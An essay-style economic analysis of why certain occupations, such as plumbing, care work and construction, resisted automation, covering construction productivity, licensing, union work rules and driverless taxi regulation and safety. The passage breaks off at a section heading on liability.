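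Many of a servant's tasks, such as tidying bedrooms and dusting shelves, were never mechanized. Domestic service collapsed anyway because householders, mostly wives, did those tasks without pay. Time-use surveys suggest that full-time housewives spent about as long on housework in the 1960s as in the 1920s. Appliances made it possible for one person to run a house without help, but servants were also leaving for better-paid jobs in factories, shops and offices, which may have mattered as much.

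### Buildings and bodies

These cases suggest that variety protects a job only when nobody can cheaply redesign the object or the site, or move the work to a place that suits the machine. Breeders could alter the tomato, shippers could put barrels in containers, and a coal company could leave a difficult seam in the ground. A plumber has to repair the pipe where it is, and the owner won't rebuild the house to make room for a robot.

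The same applies to much of the work people do on other people's bodies. A hairdresser can ask a customer to sit still, and a hospital can wheel a patient to a scanner, but neither can make bodies more uniform. A care worker dressing someone with a stiff shoulder must adjust to that shoulder, which may be worse than it was the day before.

This version also explains differences within a trade. Growers still pick most fresh-market tomatoes by hand, although these are the same species as the tomatoes in ketchup and can grow in similar fields. Shoppers mind bruises and toughness more than canneries do, which limits how far breeders can alter the fruit to suit a machine. In building, the difference is between repairs and new construction. Builders can make much of a new house in a factory, though they seldom do, but they have to repair an old house where it stands.

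Manufacturers have nevertheless standardised many of the parts used in old houses. Plumbers used to seal joints with molten lead and cut threads into iron pipe, but they can now push plastic fittings together in seconds. Such parts shorten each job, though someone still has to reach the leak. They are one reason to expect repair trades to survive but change gradually, with fewer hours spent on each repair.

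The narrower claim barely applies to schoolteachers, whose work is mostly not physical. Redesign is also a matter of degree. If repairs became expensive enough, owners would demolish more old houses or run new pipes where a machine could reach them, just as growers moved their tomatoes to flatter land.

### Explanation or hindsight?

These arguments risk being circular. If a task counts as routine because a machine can do it, saying that machines took over the routine tasks explains nothing. The claim about buildings and bodies has a similar weakness, since it is easy to decide in hindsight that a tomato could be redesigned. In 1940 it was not obvious that anyone could breed one to suit a machine that did not yet exist.

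Part of the theory passes a fairer test. Autor and colleagues measured how routine the work of 140 American industries was in 1960, before most of them had computers, so later events could not have influenced the scores. They then compared the scores with computer use in 1997. Industries whose share of routine tasks had been 10 percentage points higher ranked about 19 percentile points higher in computer adoption. But the scores explained only a tenth of the variation in adoption between industries, and where firms installed computers is weak evidence about why plumbers kept their jobs.

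The best-known attempt to look forward came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they argued that machine learning had made the old boundary between routine and non-routine tasks obsolete, and replaced it with three "engineering bottlenecks" that would hold up automation:

- **Perception and manipulation**, which covered finger and hand dexterity and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions.
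- **Creative intelligence**, such as originality and skill in the fine arts.
- **Social intelligence**, including persuasion, negotiation and caring for others.

Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to judge by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated, then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. The model put 47 percent of American employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. The figure described what might become technically possible, but many readers mistook it for an estimate of how many jobs firms would eliminate.

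A 2022 article published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics checked forecasts of this kind by following 27 occupations that widely cited writers on automation had used as examples of jobs threatened by robots and AI. Those occupations grew from 31.2 million jobs in 2008 to 33.5 million in 2019, and their share of all American jobs barely changed, from 20.7 to 20.6 percent. According to the article, losing 47 percent of all jobs in twenty years would require declines of about a quarter per decade. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations shrank that fast, and they had held 9 percent of jobs at the start.

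The results for single occupations are better evidence about variety than the total is. Between 2008 and 2018, the number of telemarketers fell by 51 percent and the number of computer programmers by 41 percent. The numbers of janitors, landscapers and welders each changed by no more than 1.2 percent. Because total employment grew by 6.6 percent, these manual occupations' share of it fell slightly, but the losses that writers had predicted did not appear. The number of welders had already fallen by 17 percent in the previous decade.

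The check does not settle whether Frey and Osborne were wrong. The 27 occupations came from several authors, not from Frey and Osborne's high-risk list, and the data end in 2019, before the recent advances in AI. The check is better evidence against the idea that employment changes soon after a machine appears in the laboratory.

The assumption that machines need written rules has also proved wrong. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as everyday examples of non-routine tasks. Machines now do both. Engineers built driving systems that learned from examples instead of writing down the tacit rules of driving, which Autor described in 2014 as an attempt at an "end-run" around Polanyi's problem. Self-driving cars are an exception to the pattern of tomatoes and containers, because nobody rebuilt the streets for them. But they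 took a long time. Narayanan notes that the self-driving company Waymo began testing on public roads more than fifteen years ago.

A robot that learned in this way would not need to do the same crawl-space repair eight times to justify its setup cost, because that cost would be lower. If it could find its own way to the pipe and needed only $50 of a technician's time, the repair would cost $70, compared with $120 for the plumber, even though no other house had a crawl space quite like this one.

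## Why has construction productivity stood still?

A plumber has to work with an old house as it is, but the builder of a new one chooses the design, the materials and often the site. New construction should therefore have been open to the kind of redesign that mechanised tomato picking, and some of it was. Excavators replaced gangs of workers who dug with shovels, cranes took over the lifting, and concrete now arrives ready mixed. Yet output per worker, as measured in official statistics, is lower than in 1970.

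Goolsbee and Syverson (2022), in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*, calculated value added per worker, which is what builders earn minus what they spend on materials and other purchases, adjusted for inflation. It grew faster in construction than in the whole economy during the 1950s and well into the 1960s, but by 2020 it was about 40 percent lower than in 1970. Yeh (2025), in *Five Decades of Decline*, estimates that construction productivity fell by more than 30 percent. In manufacturing, labour productivity rose more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

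Builders' stock of capital grew 7.8-fold from 1950 to 2020, compared with 6.5-fold for the whole economy, so they did not lack equipment. But most of the important machines came early. Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, notes that bulldozers, concrete mixers and cranes have been available since the 1950s, and that changes since then have been incremental. Industrial machines rose from 4 percent of construction costs in 1948 to 12 percent in 1968, slipped to 10 percent in the 1970s and have stayed there. Productivity rose while builders were mechanizing quickly and stopped rising at about the time mechanization slowed.

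The machines also did little for the parts of a house that now cost the most. *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024* (Lynch, 2025), a survey for the National Association of Home Builders, found that excavation and foundations made up only about a tenth of the cost of building a house. Plumbing, wiring, heating and interior finishes made up 43 percent.

Other countries have the same problem in a milder form. Goolsbee and Syverson found that construction productivity in 29 mostly rich countries grew by an average of 0.4 percent a year between 1996 and 2019, against 1.6 percent for those economies overall. It fell in 16 of the 29. *Labor Productivity in Construction* (Potter 2025) compares construction costs across countries since 1964 and finds similar trends.

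### Is the stagnation real?

Statisticians know what customers spend on buildings, but not directly how much building they get for it. They have to divide spending by a price index:

$$\text{productivity}=\frac{\text{spending}\,/\,\text{price index}}{\text{workers}}$$

If houses improve and the price index records only that they cost more, measured output will be too low. From 1970 the construction index rose by 5.47 percent a year and the index for the whole economy by 3.37 percent, a difference that compounds to a factor of 2.7 over fifty years. When Goolsbee and Syverson replaced the construction index with the general one, measured construction productivity grew almost as fast as productivity in the rest of the economy.

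This doesn't prove that the construction index is wrong, because prices would also have risen faster in construction than elsewhere if builders really had become less productive. Goolsbee and Syverson looked for other causes, such as unusually fast growth in wages, materials prices or profit margins, and found nothing nearly large enough to explain the difference. So either builders needed more labour and materials for each building, or the index missed improvements in quality.

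Counting homes avoids the need for the index. Firms that build single-family homes completed 2.63 houses per employee each year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. For apartments, the number fell from 10.6 to 10.0. But the average house grew from 1,660 square feet in 1973 to 2,480 in 2020. Output per employee in single-family building, measured in floor area, rose by 0.5 percent a year after 1990, a quarter of the economy-wide rate. These measures are imperfect because they count only the building firms' own employees, and subcontractors supplied 44 percent of the hours worked on single-family houses in 2012.

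Quality is harder to measure than floor area, and the most thorough attempt is Garcia and Molloy's *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction* (2025). They used a builders' cost guide to price eight types of house, holding details fixed down to the material of the kitchen countertop. From 1987 to 2019, the cost of these houses rose by an average of 3.2 percent a year, the same rate as the official price index for single-family homes. If quality improvements had been inflating the index, it should have risen faster than the cost of these houses.

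Garcia and Molloy also estimated how large the error from unmeasured quality improvements could be. Houses that tax assessors rate highly sell for about 18 percent more than otherwise similar ones. Even if no new house had been of high quality in 1987 and every new house had been in 2019, the index would have overstated price growth by only about 0.5 percentage points a year. A statistical bound on all unobserved improvements put the overstatement at 0.8 points at most. After allowing for other kinds of building and several smaller errors, Garcia and Molloy put the total bias at less than 0.75 points a year. Correcting for a bias of that size would erase the official decline in productivity since 1987 but would not show any growth.

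Goldman Sachs corrects the figures by about the same amount, reducing the fall in construction productivity between 1990 and 2024 from 1.0 percent a year to 0.3 percent. Productivity in the wider economy grew by about 2 percent a year over much of that period, so better measurement closes roughly a quarter of the gap between the two.

Productivity appears to have grown in some kinds of construction. US government statisticians measured it in four construction industries, using price indices designed for each. Once they counted subcontractors' hours, productivity had grown by 1.2 percent a year in single-family housing and 1.9 percent in apartment buildings between 1987 and 2016. In factory construction, it grew by 5.5 percent a year from 2006 to 2016. It fell in road and bridge building. The four industries accounted for only about 11 percent of construction hours, and the statisticians thought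 it too early to judge the rest. Their results make it hard to believe that something inherent in building makes all construction stagnate.

| Measure | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker, all construction | 1970–2020 | Down about 40% | Goolsbee and Syverson |
| Official productivity, corrected for the largest likely bias | 1987–2019 | Roughly flat | Garcia and Molloy |
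| Floor area per employee, single-family homes | 1990–2020 | Up 0.5% a year | Goolsbee and Syverson |
| Labour hours per 100 square feet of house | 1962 to recent years | 85 to about 86.5 | Potter |
| Labour productivity in 200 building tasks | 1976–1998 | Up 31% on average | Garcia and Molloy, citing earlier research |
| Labour productivity in 40 building tasks | 1954–2003 | No gain on average | Potter |

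The gains in the sample of 200 tasks don't necessarily contradict the figures for whole houses. Individual tasks can speed up while a house takes as long as ever to build, because there are more tasks to do. A carpenter fixes a stud faster with a nail gun than with a hammer, but modern codes also require more metal ties to hold the frame together in a hurricane, and builders must take more safety precautions. Some of that extra work makes the building safer, which productivity figures may not fully reflect.

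There is one more sign of trouble in the national accounts. Output per unit of materials rose until the late 1960s and has declined ever since, according to Goolsbee and Syverson. Over the same seventy years, materials and other purchases fell from 60.5 to 48.9 percent of builders' revenue, while labour's share rose from 33.6 to 41.9 percent. If builders had been steadily replacing site work with finished components, one would expect the opposite. (Changes in the use of subcontractors, whose work the accounts treat as a purchase, could explain some of the shift.)

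### Small projects, small firms

In most industries, efficient producers take business from inefficient ones, which raises average productivity even if no single firm improves. Goolsbee and Syverson tested whether this happened in construction by comparing states between 1972 and 2017. States where construction was more productive did not gain a larger share of the country's building, and over five-year periods they tended to lose some. Builders in a cheap state cannot ship houses to an expensive one, but they could in principle open a branch there, or buyers could move, so something was keeping business from shifting to the more productive builders.

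D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, blame local land-use rules. They extended the count of homes built per construction worker back to 1900 and found that it was flat until about 1940, rose steeply until 1970 and then fell sharply. While it was rising, it often grew faster than the number of cars per car worker. In that period, the developer William Levitt's crews worked like an assembly line, moving from lot to lot on Long Island and repeating the same step on more than 17,000 nearly identical houses. By 2022, general contractors were building 0.98 homes per employee, almost the same as the 0.96 in 1939, while annual output per car worker had risen from about 5 cars to 25.

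Homes were larger in 2022 than in 1939, and more construction workers now renovate old buildings instead of putting up new ones. D'Amico and colleagues reckon that, after adjusting for both changes, productivity would be flat at best since 1970.

Their explanation starts with the permit. Neighbours object more to a hundred houses than to four, so a large project is less likely to win approval. In their model, the probability of approval for a project of $b$ homes is

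$$a(b)=\left(\frac{b_0}{b}\right)^{\rho}$$

where $b_0$ is a size small enough to be certain of approval and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how strict the rules are. Suppose $b_0$ is a single house. With $\rho$ at 0.5, a 4-house project has a 50 percent chance and a 100-house project 10 percent. With $\rho$ at 0.2, the large project's chance rises to 40 percent. Under strict rules, then, developers propose small projects. They cannot supervise a hundred scattered sites as closely as two big ones, so their firms stay small too. A small firm has few houses over which to spread the cost of a new machine or method, and it invests less in both. This is the setup-cost problem again, except that a planning board determines how often a builder can repeat the job.

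Much of the evidence fits the idea that regulation has held back construction productivity by keeping projects and firms small. Two-fifths of workers in single-family construction work at firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2 percent in manufacturing. Housebuilders with at least 500 employees complete four times as many homes per employee as those with fewer than 20. The share of housing built in large developments has fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. After 1970, patents per employee rose sharply in manufacturing but declined in construction. Garcia and Molloy find that productivity grew more slowly in metropolitan areas with tighter regulation, and that slow permitting was the kind of regulation most consistently linked to slower growth.

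The size of the effect is much less certain. Moving from rules like Atlanta's to rules like San Francisco's is associated with about 5 percent less revenue per construction employee, which is small compared with the 40 percent fall. The fourfold difference between large and small housebuilders overstates the effect of size, because efficiency also makes firms grow. D'Amico and colleagues assume that half of the link between size and productivity is causal. On that assumption, residential builders would be about 60 percent more productive if they were as large as manufacturers. That gain would almost exactly reverse the 40 percent fall (0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96), but it would leave construction far short of manufacturing's ninefold rise.

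Goldman Sachs reaches a similar conclusion by comparing countries. It estimates that tighter regulation has cut American construction productivity growth by 0.7 percentage points a year since the 1960s, nearly cancelling the 0.8 points that new technology added. Measured construction productivity has fallen by 0.6 percent a year since 1965, while productivity in the wider economy has risen by 1.6 percent. Without the tighter regulation, construction productivity would have risen by 0.1 percent a year. Correcting for mismeasurement might raise that to 0.8 percent, if the bias since 1990 also applied earlier. By this rough estimate, regulation and mismeasurement together account for about two-thirds of the gap, leaving about a third unexplained.

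Building codes are part of the reason. They govern how to build, while land-use rules govern what may go on a plot. The United States has around 20,000 jurisdictions that issue permits. Most start from the same model codes but adopt them at different speeds, and Potter reports that some states still use editions from 2012 and 2015. Many codes also prescribe the method instead of the result, so someone who invents a stronger or cheaper wall may have to get the code changed before anyone can use it. The model code took more than a decade to include tall buildings with heavy timber frames. Codes save lives, and although they raise the cost of a house, they don't necessarily slow productivity growth. They do the most harm to manufacturers that need to sell the same product everywhere.

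Subcontracting is another obstacle. A typical builder hires separate firms for the foundations, frame, wiring, plumbing and drywall, and they work from drawings that omit many details. The electrician knows from local custom where the plumber's pipes will probably run. Potter argues that this reliance on custom and tacit knowledge makes new methods risky, because somebody has to pay for extra design and training, and one misunderstanding can delay every trade that follows. AT&T had similar trouble with automatic switching, but it owned the whole system and could eventually order the change, while nobody on a building site has that much authority over the firms involved.

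### Moving the work into a factory

If building sites are too varied for machines, the obvious remedy is to build houses in factories. There, the same workers can repeat the same steps with the same tools, and rain doesn't stop them. Reformers have been proposing this for a century.

But a manufacturer must divide a factory-built house into pieces that fit on a truck, strengthen them for the journey and pay a crew to join them on site. According to Potter, a factory can usually serve only the area within about a day's drive, which is a small part of an already modest market. Americans buy roughly 1 million new single-family homes a year, compared with 15 million cars and 100 billion aluminium cans. Slopes, soils, climates and local rules also vary enough to make houses hard to standardise, and Potter finds little evidence that buyers' desire for a unique home is to blame.

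Unstable demand makes a factory riskier still. Output of new single-family homes fell by about 70 percent between 2005 and 2009. If a factory has fixed costs of $20 million a year and sells 1,000 houses, those costs come to $20,000 per house. If sales drop by 70 percent, they rise to about $67,000 per house, and the firm probably fails. A conventional builder can stop hiring subcontractors. But housing was also cyclical in the 1950s and 1960s, when productivity was rising, so unstable demand explains why factories are fragile better than it explains why productivity stopped rising around 1970.

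In 1969 the federal government tried to solve the problem of scale with Operation Breakthrough, launched by George Romney, the housing secretary and a former head of American Motors. His department chose 22 industrial building systems and used them to put up nearly 3,000 homes on nine sites, hoping that cities would relax their codes and large orders would follow. Few of the systems lasted. President Nixon suspended most new federal housing subsidies in 1973, which removed much of the demand the manufacturers were counting on, and homebuilding collapsed soon afterwards. The programme showed that the systems could produce habitable homes, but it never gave a factory the long, steady run of orders it needed to bring down its costs.

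**Manufactured homes**, the successors to mobile homes, are the best evidence that factories can cut construction costs. Workers assemble them on a steel chassis in a factory, and trucks deliver them nearly complete. Since 1976 they have followed a single national code instead of thousands of local ones. They cost roughly half as much per square foot as houses built on site, not counting land, though some of that difference comes from simpler designs and cheaper finishes rather than from factory production. Yet annual shipments have fallen from more than 500,000 in the early 1970s to about 100,000 in recent years. Many towns ban manufactured homes from ordinary residential streets, and buyers often have to borrow on worse terms than those of a normal mortgage. Prefabricated homes of all kinds have fallen from about a third of new American housing at their peak to 5 percent, according to Goldman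 Sachs.

Katerra, a Californian company founded in 2015, tried to escape the subcontracting problem by designing buildings, making the components and running the sites itself. It raised about $2 billion, with the Japanese investor SoftBank as its main backer, but filed for bankruptcy in June 2021 after cost overruns and delayed projects. Katerra bought contractors and opened factories before settling on a standard product, so it had a manufacturer's fixed costs but was not making the same product repeatedly. Its failure is stronger evidence against that strategy than against prefabrication in general.

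Prefabrication can become normal in a country without making its housing cheap. In Sweden, which has gone furthest, factories make the timber walls, or whole sections, of more than four-fifths of new detached houses. Firms there have had decades to refine their systems, and the long winter gives them a good reason to work indoors. Yet Swedish construction is still among the most expensive in Europe. High wages and demanding energy standards account for some of that, and Swedish houses might cost even more if carpenters built them outdoors.

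Moving construction work into factories can also make a country appear to need fewer construction workers when it has automated very little. If a carpenter leaves a building site to assemble wall panels in a factory, statisticians count the job as manufacturing instead of construction, even though the carpenter may still be nailing studs together.

### What if site labour cost nothing?

Site labour is a large part of the price of a new house. In Lynch's survey, the average new single-family house sold for $665,298 in 2024, and construction accounted for $428,215 of that, or 64.4 percent. The survey doesn't separate labour from materials, but Potter estimates that labour is about half of construction costs. Site labour would then be about $214,000, or 32 percent of the price.

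Now suppose that machines did all of this work for nothing, and that every other cost stayed the same:

| Part of the price | Average house, 2024 | With free site labour |
|---|---|---|
| Site labour | $214,000 | $0 |
| Materials, permit fees and design | $214,000 | $214,000 |
| Finished lot | $91,000 | $91,000 |
| Builder's profit | $73,000 | $73,000 |
| Overhead | $38,000 | $38,000 |
| Financing, marketing and sales commission | $35,000 | $35,000 |
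| **Total** | **$665,000** | **$451,000** |

The house would still cost more than two-thirds as much as before. If profit, financing and commission shrank in proportion to the price, the total would fall by 38 percent, to about $412,000. But labour may be less than half of construction costs. With Goolsbee and Syverson's figure of 41.9 percent for the whole sector, the price would fall by only 27 percent. The starting figures are also uncertain, because only 41 builders gave Lynch usable answers, and their houses were more expensive than the national average.

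Free labour is an extreme assumption. A robot that halved the cost of site work would cut the price by about 16 percent, before counting the costs of its mistakes and human supervision.

Materials are the largest remaining cost, and automation on the site would do little to reduce it, because even a very capable machine would need the same lumber, drywall and concrete. Factories already produce these in huge volumes, and Potter doubts that they could become much cheaper. If automation also spread through sawmills, quarries and trucking, materials would get cheaper too, so the table understates how much economy-wide automation could reduce costs.

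Rules account for much of what remains. NAHB's *Home Building Regulatory Cost Burdens Increased 40% from 2021 to 2026* (2026) attributes $131,734 of the price of a new house, or 26.4 percent, to government regulation, including more than $40,000 for changes in building codes. NAHB represents builders and campaigns against many of these rules, and its total leaves out what buyers gain from sound wiring or proper drains. The costs are already spread across several rows of the table, so adding them would count them twice. Many of them would remain even if carpentry were fully automated, and a builder who could frame a house overnight might still wait months for the permit.

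Buyers might not receive the whole saving. D'Amico and colleagues point out that the cost of the structure explains only a small part of why homes cost more in some places than in others. Where towns allow few new houses, prices depend mainly on how much buyers will pay to live there. If building became $214,000 cheaper in such a town, developers would bid more for the few lots with permission to build, and much of the saving would go to the landowners.

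## Did licences, work rules and liability keep machines out, and would they still?

Land-use rules limit what anyone may build, with or without machines. Other rules govern the work itself. Governments license workers or set a minimum number of staff, unions bargain over new equipment, and courts decide who pays when somebody gets hurt. These affect a firm's choice between a worker and a machine in different ways, and some make the machine more attractive.

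### Blocking a machine or raising the price of labour

A licence is a government's permission to work in an occupation. It blocks a machine only if the law reserves the task itself for a licence holder, and many licensing laws ask for less than that. A licensed electrician may have to take responsibility for the wiring, but an unlicensed helper can pull the cable, and so could a robot. In such trades the licence mostly raises wages, because it limits how many people can compete for the work. Suppose a repair would cost $100 if anyone could do it, but costs $120 because only licensed plumbers may. A machine that did the job for $110, including a plumber's time to check it, would lose money in the open market and pay for itself in the licensed one. (These figures are invented.)

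Staffing minimums set how many people must be on duty for each patient, child or vehicle. An employer may buy any machine, but can't use it to cut staff below the minimum. In 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates American nursing homes, adopted a rule requiring 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, at least 2.45 of them from aides. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), the order that withdrew the rule, gives these figures. A home with 100 residents would have needed 348 hours a day. If a lifting machine saved 40 of those hours, a home already at the minimum would still have had to pay for all 348, though the machine might have reduced the strain on aides' backs.

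American states set similar ratios for child care, often one adult for every four infants, and US airlines must put at least two pilots in the cockpit. Employers can still automate work that doesn't count towards the minimum, such as laundry or billing.

A union agreement can forbid a machine, or allow it but require the employer to keep paying the workers it replaces, which critics call featherbedding. Like licences, higher union wages give employers more reason to buy machines. But employers and unions can renegotiate a contract without asking voters or legislators, so an employer that expects a large enough saving can buy the union's consent.

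Liability leaves the task open to machines and charges for their mistakes. A firm that fears lawsuits adds the expected cost of harm to both sides of the usual comparison:

$$\frac{R}{A_K}+p_M L_M < W+p_H L_H$$

As before, $R/A_K$ is the machine's cost per unit of the task and $W$ is the wage cost. The machine causes harm on one unit with probability $p_M$ and the worker with probability $p_H$, and the firm then pays $L_M$ or $L_H$. If courts treat the two alike, liability adds less to the cost of whichever makes fewer costly mistakes. Liability becomes a barrier to a safe machine when juries punish a machine's errors more heavily than a person's, or when insurers have seen too few claims to set a price.

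### Licensed and unlicensed work since 1910

In 2025, 21.6 percent of employed Americans held a licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*. Estimates for the early 1950s are around 5 percent. Licences therefore covered few workers between 1940 and 1970, when it was hardest for an occupation to keep a steady share of employment.

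If licences had kept machines out, heavily licensed occupations should also have held up better than the rest. They didn't, at least not consistently:

| Occupations | Workers with a licence, 2025 (%) | Share of US employment, 1910–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 58 | Up almost sixfold |
| Teaching | 48 | More than doubled |
| Personal care and service | 30 | Up by about four-fifths |
| Mechanics and repairers | 19 | Up at least tenfold |
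| Construction | 16 | Down by almost a third |
| Farm labourers | 9 | Down by more than nine-tenths |
| Building cleaning and maintenance | 7 | Up about sixfold |

Cleaners gained share about as fast as healthcare workers, though hardly any cleaners hold a licence. Even now, only a third of healthcare support workers, the group that includes most aides, have one. The comparison is rough because the licence figures are from 2025 and the groups in the two columns don't match exactly. The construction figure also understates the reach of licensing, since one contractor's licence can cover a whole crew. But no plausible correction would make licensing a general explanation of which occupations lasted.

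Licensing did more to keep people out of law and medicine than to keep machines out. Until about 1970, strict requirements for lawyers and law schools held down the number of lawyers, much as medical schools' limits on enrolment did for physicians. The number of lawyers and judges then rose from 272,000 to 927,000 in thirty years, partly because the restrictions weakened and partly because Americans had more laws to litigate.

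### Elevators, locomotives and docks

Automatic elevators took half a century to catch on, partly because passengers feared them and partly because the technology took time to develop. Early riders walked in, looked for the operator and walked out again, according to an NPR report carried by WLRN (2015). The Health Care Blog, quoting an elevator engineer, dates electronic signal control to 1924, automatic doors to 1948 and what it calls the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in a Dallas office building. Managing the morning rush in an office tower was harder than serving a quiet building. Some busy buildings automated part of the operator's job in the 1920s, decades before they could automate all of it. They used dual controls, with push buttons for quiet periods and an operator for rush hours, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*.

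A 1945 strike by New York's elevator operators kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost $100 million in lost taxes. It showed how much power the operators had and gave building owners a good reason to want elevators that ran without them. Once automatic elevators could handle a large building, the number of operators in the city fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, by a union president's estimate in Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963).

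Railway firemen held out longer because they had a contract. On a steam locomotive the fireman kept the boiler supplied with fuel and water, and a diesel locomotive gave him much less to do. In 1936 the firemen's union asked for a national rule that the new locomotives carry a fireman anyway, and most American railways agreed the following February. The railways later explained that they had few diesels at the time, according to Emergency Board No. 208 (1985), a panel the president appointed when the dispute resumed decades later. Large railways had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives in 1937, and six of the nine railways on the negotiating committee had no diesels. The concession cost them almost nothing until diesels replaced steam locomotives in the 1950s.

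Railways found it hard to remove firemen from diesel locomotives. In 1950 the firemen's union struck for six days to get a second fireman on diesels, and won an agreement that kept one fireman on nearly every locomotive. The railways tried to drop firemen from freight and yard trains in 1956 and failed. By 1963 they were claiming that unnecessary workers cost them $600 million a year, according to The Harvard Crimson (1963), while trucks, barges and pipelines were competing for their freight.

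A presidential commission held 96 days of hearings and concluded in 1962 that thousands of firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. In Canada, a royal commission had already reached the same conclusion about freight and yard engines, and the union had then agreed to let trains run without firemen. The American commission suggested paying off junior firemen. A man with five years' service, for example, would get 60 percent of his pay for 36 months. A railway would recover that sum, equal to 21.6 months of full pay, in under two years from the wages it no longer owed.

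In August 1963, with the two sides still unable to agree and a national strike threatening, Congress imposed arbitration in a peacetime labour dispute for the first time. The arbitrators found almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains "not necessary", Time reported, but let the union keep a tenth of the jobs in each district. The newest firemen lost their jobs with severance pay. Those with two to ten years' service could stay unless the railway moved them to comparable work, with their earnings guaranteed for five years. The award had no force in states whose laws fixed the size of train crews, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969). Even in 1985 the firemen's representatives rejected a national agreement, by 46 to 43, because it would have sent their remaining jobs to arbitration.

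Almost fifty years passed between the first agreement and that vote. But most of the jobs lost their protection about ten years after diesels replaced steam, so ten years is the better guide to how long the contract kept an unneeded worker on a typical train.

In 1960, four years after the first container voyage, the dockers' union on the American west coast gave up rules that had kept extra men in each gang and made them handle some cargo twice. In return, employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for retirement and income guarantees, and promised that machines would not cost registered dockers their jobs. In Britain, a statutory scheme made registered dockers very hard to dismiss until Parliament abolished it in 1989. By then the container had already eliminated most of their jobs through voluntary redundancy and retirement, which shows that protecting the people in an occupation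 doesn't preserve the occupation.

Some dockers still keep machines out. When those on the US East and Gulf coasts struck in October 2024, partly over automation, Fortune (2024) compared them with the elevator operators. Their new contract bans fully automated terminals until 2030, although Rotterdam has had a largely automated one since 1993. Automated terminals haven't always moved containers faster than conventional ones, so American employers may have less to gain from fighting the ban than the railways had from removing firemen.

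### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the best current test of whether rules keep machines out, because the machine can do the job and the rules differ from place to place. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by September 2026 it was carrying passengers in 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its fleet has grown from 700 cars in early 2025 to about 4,000 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*).

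Waymo was still expanding its service in October. On October 14, it stopped restricting who could ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month, it began adding nearly 250 square miles in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). But Americans have 298 million registered vehicles, and driverless cars provided less than 1 percent of the country's ride-hailing in 2025.

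State governments have made most of the decisions to allow driverless cars. Texas and Florida passed laws that allow them and stop cities from banning them. California's regulators issue permits for the whole state, and in 2023 they let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco over city officials' objections. In August 2026 Waymo received permission to serve Sacramento and San Diego (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*).

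New York and Massachusetts both dropped plans to legalise driverless taxis. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial pilots of the taxis everywhere in the state except New York City, then withdrew the plan a month later. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes the company's exclusion from the city to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions, not to any failing in the cars. In Massachusetts, the governor's office dropped a clause that would have legalised driverless taxis after meeting labour leaders, including a union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on Boston Globe reporting. *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that the unions were still rallying in October, when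 several groups warned a transportation committee about the economic and safety risks of driverless cars.

Four members of the Minneapolis city council proposed requiring every driverless car to carry a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, with immediate access to the brakes and steering. Waymo called this a de facto ban, and economically the company is right, because a taxi firm saves money by removing the driver and the rule would put one back. The 1937 firemen's agreement similarly required a fireman on diesel locomotives, but the union won it before diesels were widely used.

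#### Crashes and claims

The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200. The count includes only crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police, which the researchers had to judge from written descriptions. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent rarer overall. The full study, *Rise of the machines*, adds that the driverless cars were seldom the main cause of their crashes.

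Insurance claims show an even larger difference, although Waymo helped to produce the figures, working with the reinsurer Swiss Re. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles* compares claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers, and reports 88 percent fewer for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims, while human drivers would have had 78 and 26, according to Human Progress' *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human driven vehicles*. With only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 72 to 99 percent.

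Neither comparison covers the cities that Waymo has entered since 2024. IIHS also warns that companies don't have to report their mileage and only Waymo does so voluntarily, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. American mutual insurers want more evidence on the frequency, severity and causes of claims, and on repair costs, before they price driverless miles differently, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026).

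#### Who pays

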